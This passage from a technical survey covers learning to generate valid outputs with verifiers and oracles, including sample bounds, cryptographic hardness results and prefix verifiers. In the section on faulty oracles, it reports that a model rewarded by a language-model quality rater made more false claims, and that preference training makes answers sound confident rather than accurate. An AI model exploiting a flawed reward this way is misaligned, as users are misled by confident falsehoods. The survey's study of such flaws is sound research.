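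They assume that some verifier in a known class always agrees with the oracle. They also assume that, for most problems, the generator has at least some minimum chance of proposing a correct next step after any correct beginning. If this chance is one half and a solution has 20 steps, the generator alone may succeed only once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier, 16 tries per step give at least a 99% chance of finishing.

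A learned verifier can accept a wrong step, which leads to a wrong solution, or reject a correct one. A wrongful rejection often does less harm because the generator can try again, but it may end in an unnecessary "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues train the verifier on steps that the generator proposes in response to the verifier's decisions, and the oracle corrects the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the learning algorithm wrongly accepts at most A steps and wrongly rejects at most B before it has learned the rule. After training on m problems, the system gives a wrong solution with probability on the order of A/m and makes a wrongful rejection with probability on the order of B/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

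The alternative is to learn from m recorded sessions in which the generator worked with a perfect verifier, with every step labelled correctly. Balcan and colleagues construct a problem on which this does much worse:

- There are n rare steps, of which a fixed fraction are wrong.
- There is a far larger set of common steps, and exactly one of them is wrong.
- The generator normally proposes common steps. Once a verifier has rejected a correct step, however, it proposes the wrong common step half the time.

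A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings don't show how the generator behaves after such a rejection, and they probably don't include the wrong common step. A learned verifier that rejects common steps it hasn't seen will reject many correct ones. If it accepts them instead, a single mistaken rejection of a rare step can lead the generator to propose the wrong common step, which the verifier then accepts.

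Any learner that uses only the recordings must therefore either wrongly reject a step in at least 3/64 of cases or wrongly accept one with probability on the order of n/m. A learner trained on its own sessions wrongly accepts with probability on the order of 1/m and wrongly rejects with probability on the order of n/m. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for n = 1,000 and m = 100,000 its wrong acceptance rate is 0.001% instead of 1%.

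Because of those constants, the theorem does not establish a large gap for small problems, though it shows that the gap grows with n. If a quarter of the rare steps are wrong, the proven minimum for learning from recordings is about 0.0011 · n/m. This is higher than 1/m only when n is above about 900, even before counting the other learner's constants.

The oracle's answers can still come from stored data. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner has a list of them, it can look up whether a proposed step fits one. But it must ask about the steps that arise in its own sessions. The proof also requires an oracle that makes no mistakes, and the algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation.

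The theorem assumes a fixed generator, so it does not directly apply to training that changes the generator, but Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with it. They trained the 8B model with two methods that both scored answers by the share of correct claims. One method used pairs of better and worse answers collected once from the original model, and it reduced wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%. The other judged new answers throughout training and reduced wrong claims to 40.6%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

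### When the oracle is wrong

Random mistakes by the oracle have a limited effect because they average out over many queries. If the oracle rejects each valid output 10% of the time, each valid output earns an average reward of 0.9. In the example with 20% initial invalidity and β = 0.2, the optimal model then produces invalid outputs 0.28% of the time instead of 0.17%.

Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose the oracle always approves certain invalid outputs that make up 2% of what the starting model generates. Then about 2.6% of outputs are invalid at the optimum, and the share of wrongly approved outputs rises from 2% to 2.4%. Further queries cannot remove these outputs because the oracle gives the same answer every time. If the oracle instead always rejects a group of valid outputs that made up 8% of the original total, their share would fall below 0.1%, and the loss would not show up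 in the oracle's answers.

Chen and colleagues' fact-checker can make mistakes of the first kind because it rejects an answer only if the stored passages contradict it. A false statement about something the passages do not mention receives the full reward.

Test suites can wrongly reject valid outputs. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a problem in real software, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A model rewarded by such tests would learn to avoid some correct solutions.

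OpenAI had encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public version has 731 problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An oracle can also judge something other than validity. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the 8B model for general quality, as rated by a language model, the share of wrong claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. People can have a similar bias, and *TIAR* argues that training on human preferences makes answers sound confident at the expense of accuracy.

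Developers can look for both kinds of mistake by having a more careful judge recheck a random sample of the oracle's decisions, which needs to include both acceptances and rejections. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that models often fail. Such an audit is well suited to finding correct solutions that the tests reject, but it can easily miss wrong solutions that the tests accept.

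## 2015 to 2026: when learning to generate is computationally intractable

Even with plenty of valid examples and an oracle that never makes mistakes, a learner may have no fast way to build a generator. Results based on cryptography prove this for some classes because they rule out every fast learner, whereas the NP-hardness of the 2018 optimisation routine does not.

### Evaluating and generating

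Evaluating a distribution means computing the probability it gives to a particular output, and generating means drawing an output from it. In the 2018 task, the learner evaluates models to measure their loss and generates from them to measure their invalidity. Both are easy with a trigram model, because it generates one word at a time and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. With other distributions, only one of them is easy.

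Digital signatures can be used to define a distribution that is easier to evaluate than to generate from. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose each message has exactly one valid signature, and the distribution is over pairs of a random ℓ-bit message and its signature. Anyone with the public key can compute the probability of a pair, which is 1/2^ℓ if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. But generating a new pair without the secret key requires forging a signature.

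The reverse is true of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. Generating a string only requires running the program on a random seed. But a fast way to compute a given string's probability would reveal whether any seed produces it, and that would distinguish the program's output from random bits.

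In 1994, Kearns and co-authors studied both tasks as learning problems, in which the learner sees samples from an unknown distribution and must produce a program that either evaluates it or generates from it. Xiao reports in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (2010) that neither problem is always harder. Under reasonable assumptions, the 1994 paper gives a class of distributions that are easy to learn to generate from but hard to learn to evaluate, and Moni Naor later found a class for which the opposite holds.

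### Learning to create and learning to classify

Xiao compares learning to generate with learning to classify, using music as an example. "Learning to create" means hearing pieces by Beethoven and producing a program that composes similar ones. "Learning to appreciate" means hearing pieces that a listener has labelled as pleasing or not and predicting how she would label others.

The main theorem covers all labelling rules and all generators that a circuit of size n² can compute. It states that if no fast algorithm can learn to classify inputs that some fast program can generate, then no fast algorithm can learn to create valid outputs.

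The proof shows how a fast method for learning to create could also be used to learn to classify. Given labelled pieces of music, the method would produce a program that generates more of them. That program might not be able to label a new piece, because it might choose a label first and then compose a piece to match. However, Kearns and co-authors had shown that a fast method for learning to create would also break pseudorandom functions, which makes it possible to recover an input to a small circuit from its output. Roughly, the learner could take the new piece, find random bits that would have led the program to generate it, and read off the label.

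The theorem fails for some narrower classes. Xiao gives classes that are hard to classify but easy to generate from, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Other classes, including several natural ones, are easy to classify but hard to generate from.

### Learning to sample from a valid set

De, Diakonikolas and Servedio study learning to generate without queries in *Learning from satisfying assignments* (2015), first released in 2012 as *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*. An unknown rule from a known class divides all n-bit strings into valid and invalid. The learner sees strings drawn uniformly from the valid ones and must produce a program whose output distribution is within total variation distance ε of that uniform distribution. The program therefore outputs an invalid string with probability at most ε, and it must also cover nearly all of the valid set.

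The examples contain enough information for this realizable task, so any remaining difficulty is computational. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited time needs on the order of D/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the VC dimension of the class. The learner can choose the smallest set in the class that contains all the examples.

An accurate classifier is not enough to generate valid outputs. Suppose 1,024 of the 2^20 (about a million) 20-bit strings are valid. A rule that rejects every string is wrong on less than 0.1% of them, but it can't be used to generate anything. A rule that accepts all the valid strings and 1,024 invalid ones is equally accurate, yet half of the strings it accepts are invalid. To reduce that half to 1%, the rule could accept only about ten of the million invalid strings.

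Classification normally limits the additive error, the share of all strings that the rule gets wrong. A generator needs the number of errors to be small relative to the number of valid strings. De and colleagues note that the hardest cases often have very few valid strings.

Even a rule that perfectly distinguishes valid strings from invalid ones may not be enough to generate valid strings efficiently. If 2^50 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits are valid, drawing random strings until one passes takes about 10^15 draws on average.

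### The three ingredients

De and colleagues show that a class has a fast learner if three kinds of fast algorithm exist for it:

- A densifier uses the valid examples to find a larger set S that contains nearly all the valid strings. At least a fraction γ of S must be valid, where 1/γ is at most polynomial.
- Counting and sampling algorithms estimate how many strings S contains and draw from it almost uniformly.
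- A statistical query learner is a classification algorithm that uses only averages over labelled examples. (Its queries ask for these averages and are not validity queries.)

The learner finds S, learns a rule that separates valid from invalid strings in S, and generates by drawing from S until the rule accepts a string. This takes at most about 1/γ draws per output.

The classification algorithm can use only averages because the learner has no labels for the strings it draws from S. It can still work out averages over correctly labelled strings. Let φ(x, y) be the quantity to average for a string x with label y, and let v be the share of S that is valid. Then

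E_{x∼S}[φ(x, true label)] = E_{x∼S}[φ(x, invalid)] + v · E_{x∼valid}[φ(x, valid) − φ(x, invalid)].

The first term on the right counts every string in S as invalid, and the second corrects for the valid ones. The learner can estimate both terms from unlabelled draws and valid examples.

For example, suppose 10% of S is valid and a candidate rule accepts 12% of S, including 95% of the valid examples. If all of S were invalid, the rule's error rate would be 12%. The correction is 0.1 · (0.05 − 0.95), or −9 percentage points, so the true error rate is 3%. Counting the mistakes directly also gives 3%, because the rule wrongly accepts 2.5% of S and wrongly rejects 0.5%.

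The number of valid strings is unknown, so the learner tries a series of guesses, each 1 + ε times the last. With 100-bit strings and ε = 0.1, this takes about 730 guesses. Each guess produces a candidate generator, and the learner compares the candidates in pairs on fresh valid examples to find a good generator.

### Which valid sets are easy or hard

For halfspaces, this method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. A halfspace accepts a string if a weighted sum of the string's bits is above a threshold. For example, if each bit records whether an item is packed, a halfspace can accept exactly the selections that stay within a weight limit.

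The method also works for DNF formulas, whose valid sets are unions of boxes. With s boxes, the running time is n^O(log(s/ε)), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. De and colleagues' learner does not have to solve Pitt and Valiant's NP-hard problem of fitting a union of k boxes, because it may generate from a set that is not a union of s boxes.

Slightly richer classes are hard. If known signature schemes are secure, De and colleagues prove that no learner can run in less than exponential time for any of these:

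- intersections of two halfspaces;
- degree-2 threshold functions, which accept a string if a quadratic polynomial of its bits is above a threshold;
- 3-CNF formulas, which list conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three bits to have a particular value;
- monotone 2-CNF formulas, in which each condition requires at least one of two bits to be 1.

The proof uses a formula that checks whether a signature is valid, so the valid strings correspond to correctly signed messages. A fast learner could take a batch of signed messages and generate new ones, which would be forgeries.

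For 3-CNF formulas, the learner can closely approximate the rule by deleting conditions, as in Pitt and Valiant's classification example, but it still can't generate new valid strings quickly.

Examples can also help where knowing the rule does not. De and colleagues show this using graph automorphisms, which are rearrangements of a graph's vertices that leave its edges unchanged. They construct a problem in which sampling valid outputs from a description of the rule is hard, assuming that no fast algorithm can decide whether two graphs have the same structure. But learning to sample from examples is easy, because a learner can combine the automorphisms it has seen, applying one after another to get a further automorphism.

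### Is online learning necessary?

De and colleagues built their densifier for halfspaces from an online learner. Such a learner predicts the labels of strings one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and receives the correct label after each prediction. It may make only polynomially many mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, some classes are easy to sample from but have no fast online learner.

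Their class adapts a 1994 construction by Avrim Blum. A secret key determines a long chain of strings and which of them are valid. Given any string in the chain, a short computation can produce any later string and its label (valid or invalid). But no fast algorithm can predict a string's label from the strings after it noticeably better than random guessing. An adversary who presents the chain in reverse order can therefore make any fast online learner fail.

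A learner that only has to generate can take the earliest string among its valid examples, compute random later strings, and output those that are valid. It never generates an invalid string, and it misses only the valid strings that come before its earliest example. With 300 examples, it has about a 95% chance of missing less than 1% of the valid set. (The class includes only keys for which at least a sixth of the chain is valid, so the generator rarely needs many draws.)

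### Turning the learner's own draws into negative examples

The halving loop of Kalavasis and colleagues resembles Algorithm 1 but uses ERM instead of an online learner. The learner's first guess is a set that contains all the valid examples. The learner labels random draws from the guess invalid, fits a new set, intersects it with the guess and repeats. Here ERM returns the set in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled strings, however large that set is. The learner also needs to count the strings in intersections of sets in the class and sample from them, so that it can draw from the current guess and stop once the guess's size is within a certain polynomial factor of the valid set's.

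The "invalid" labels are probably right as long as the current guess is much too large. If the guess contains 2^20 strings and only 2^10 of them are valid, a random draw from it is valid with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that 50 draws include a valid string is at most about 5%.

These 50 draws are also enough to halve the guess. A set that contains at least half of the guess would contain none of the draws with probability at most 1/2^50. If the class has 2^30 sets, the chance that at least one such set contains none of them is below one in a million. The set that ERM returns therefore almost certainly contains less than half of the guess, so their intersection is less than half the size of the guess.

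The intersection keeps nearly all the valid strings because every set in it contains all the valid examples. Each set may still miss a few valid strings, and these losses can add up over as many as n rounds, so the algorithm draws enough examples to limit each set's loss to ε/(n + 1).

The loop has to stop before the guess is accurate. Once the guess has shrunk to 2^15 strings, 50 draws from it include a valid string about 80% of the time, and labelling that string invalid could make ERM discard part of the valid set. The final guess can serve as the set S in the earlier method, and a statistical query learner completes the remaining steps.

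For 100-bit strings, a class of 2^100 sets, 2^50 valid strings and ε = δ = 0.1, the proof's formulas give a loop that needs about 74,000 valid examples and 157 draws per round, and ends within 28 rounds. But the final guess may still be 10 million times as large as the valid set, so the generator may need on the order of 10 million draws for each output, which is polynomial but slow. For 20-bit strings, the allowed ratio between the guess and the valid set is so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

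Some classes need fewer intersections. Suppose a classification learner performs just as well after a random filter deletes all but a fraction p of its invalid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a learner needs to sample only from intersections of about n/log(1/p) sets. With p = 1/2,048, each round can reduce the guess to about a thousandth of its size instead of half, so going from 2^100 strings to around 2^50 takes about five rounds instead of 50. A learner that uses no invalid examples, like the one for Blum's chain, needs no intersections.

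### Why sampling single sets is not enough

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, in general, the algorithm needs more than sampling and counting for single sets. They assume a unique signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature under each public key. The scheme must remain secure when an attacker sees signatures on random messages. Such schemes exist under standard assumptions in number theory.

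A key-generation program turns a random seed into a public key and a secret key. A public key and a seed describe each set in the class, and every string in the set starts with the public key. The set always contains every message with its correct signature, followed by a mark of zeros. If the seed does not match the public key, the set is a decoy and also contains every message with every wrong signature, followed by a mark that includes the seed.

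Any set in the class is easy to sample from, given its description. If the seed matches, it reveals the secret key, so a program can sign random messages. If the seed doesn't match, a program can pick a random message and a random signature, check whether the signature is valid for the message, and add the appropriate mark. Counting, empirical risk minimization (ERM) and statistical query learning are also easy.

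Suppose the valid set contains only correctly signed messages. The examples reveal the public key but not the seed. ERM can choose almost any seed, because every decoy for this public key contains all the examples. If signatures are 100 bits long, a decoy is 2^100 times as large as the valid set, so almost every sample from it is invalid. The intersection of two decoys with different seeds is exactly the valid set, but sampling from it would mean forging signatures.

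Other learning methods also fail. If a fast learner came within total variation distance 1/4 of the target with probability 2/3, a forger could train it on signed messages and draw one output. With probability about 1/2 (2/3 · 3/4), that output would be a new, correctly signed message. Kalavasis and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this construction in October 2026, and that people produced the paper's other ideas and technical results.

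### What a validity oracle would change

None of these learners uses a validity oracle. With one, a learner could check its draws instead of assuming that they are invalid, so it could continue the halving loop until nearly all of the guess was valid. It would not need a statistical query learner or a guess at the number of valid strings.

This estimate is not in the paper. With 100-bit strings, 2^100 sets and 2^50 valid strings, about 300 queries per round are enough to keep halving the guess until a quarter of it is valid. One more batch of about 30,000 queries brings the invalidity below 1%. The total is about 45,000 queries, and the resulting generator does not need millions of draws per output. The learner still has to run ERM and sample from intersections, and queries do not make either faster.

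A validity oracle does not help with the signature-based class. This follows from the construction, but the paper does not state it as a theorem. The forger knows the public key, because every example contains it. A string is valid exactly when it starts with that key, its signature passes the public check, and its mark is all zeros. The forger can therefore run any learner that queries the oracle and answer the queries itself. If the learner were fast and successful, the forger would be too, so the hardness result still holds.

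The same reasoning makes the 2018 task hard. Suppose Q contains the uniform distributions over these sets, and the cap M is well above the log-loss of the best valid model. With ε1 = 0.5, a model that meets the 2018 guarantee must assign new, correctly signed messages a probability of at least about 60%. If the signature scheme is secure, no fast learner, proper or improper, can produce such a model.

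Algorithm 1 needs only polynomially many samples and queries here, but its optimisation routine must find the model with the lowest loss. That model is uniform over the smallest set containing the examples, and its description includes the seed that reveals the secret key, so finding it would break the signature scheme.

The argument probably also covers the signature-based classes of De and colleagues, because a forger with the public key can write down the formula and evaluate it. It does not automatically cover another of their results, which uses message authentication codes. These work like signatures, except that checking one requires the secret key, so a learner can't answer its own queries and an oracle would provide new information. Whether the task stays hard depends on whether the code remains secure when an attacker can ask which messages pass the check.

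### Judging prefixes instead of whole outputs

Some oracles can judge an output before it is complete. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed generator that writes one token at a time with a verifier available at deployment. The verifier accepts a prefix if some continuation would make it valid. This is easy to check for the LaTeX formulas with braces if there is no length limit. For example, `{a+b` can still become valid, but `a+b}` cannot.

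Prefix checks can reduce the number of generator calls exponentially. Suppose the generator chooses each of D bits at random and only the string of all zeros is valid. Checking only complete strings takes 2^D attempts on average, and each attempt uses D generator calls. Checking each bit as it is generated takes an average of two attempts per bit, or 2D calls in total. For D = 20, this is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

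A prefix verifier may be hard to build. Suppose an output selects items from a list and is valid if their weights add up to a given total. Checking a complete selection requires only addition, but checking a prefix requires deciding whether the remaining items can make up the rest of the total. Botta and colleagues use this problem to show that generating a valid output can be NP-hard even when checking one is easy. With a fast prefix verifier, one could quickly find a valid selection by deciding on one item at a time, so no such verifier exists unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

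A prefix verifier also does not help if the generator almost never produces a valid output. In another of the paper's examples, a D-bit string is valid if it has an even number of ones, and the output must be one that the generator could have produced. The generator chooses all but the last bit at random, then makes the number of ones odd unless the earlier bits match a secret string. Botta and colleagues state that finding a suitable output takes at least 2^(D−1) generator calls on average. A search in random order needs only about half that many, which is still exponential in D. Checking prefixes gives no information about the secret string, because any prefix shorter than D bits can be extended to a string with an even number of ones.

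Even when prefix checks work, they can distort the distribution of outputs, unlike filtering whole outputs. A prefix verifier accepts a prefix whether it has one valid continuation or a million. For example, suppose a 20-bit string is valid if it starts with 0 or if it is a 1 followed by 19 zeros. A generator that picks random bits starts with 1 half the time, and the verifier then forces all the other bits to be 0, so half of the outputs are the same string. If the generator filtered whole outputs instead, that string would be only about one in 524,000 of the accepted outputs.

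In practice, a network often has to learn to judge prefixes, as in the experiments by Janz and colleagues with Python expressions. Botta and colleagues trained a verifier for a CodeLlama model that writes test cases for Python functions. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the system erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the model's most probable tokens. They report that this improved accuracy, diversity and computational efficiency over standard methods.

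Anyone can check a complete signature, but a prefix verifier would let anyone forge a signature on any message by finding it bit by bit. If signatures were unique and 256 bits long, this would take at most 256 checks. If a scheme is secure, then, no fast program can check prefixes, though an oracle with the secret key could.

A learner with access to such an oracle could generate signed messages for as long as the oracle was available. If the oracle were available only during training, the learner would afterward have only the signatures it had collected. Under the standard definition of security, seeing signatures on messages of its choice does not enable an attacker to sign new ones, so the trained model would be unable to generate new valid outputs.
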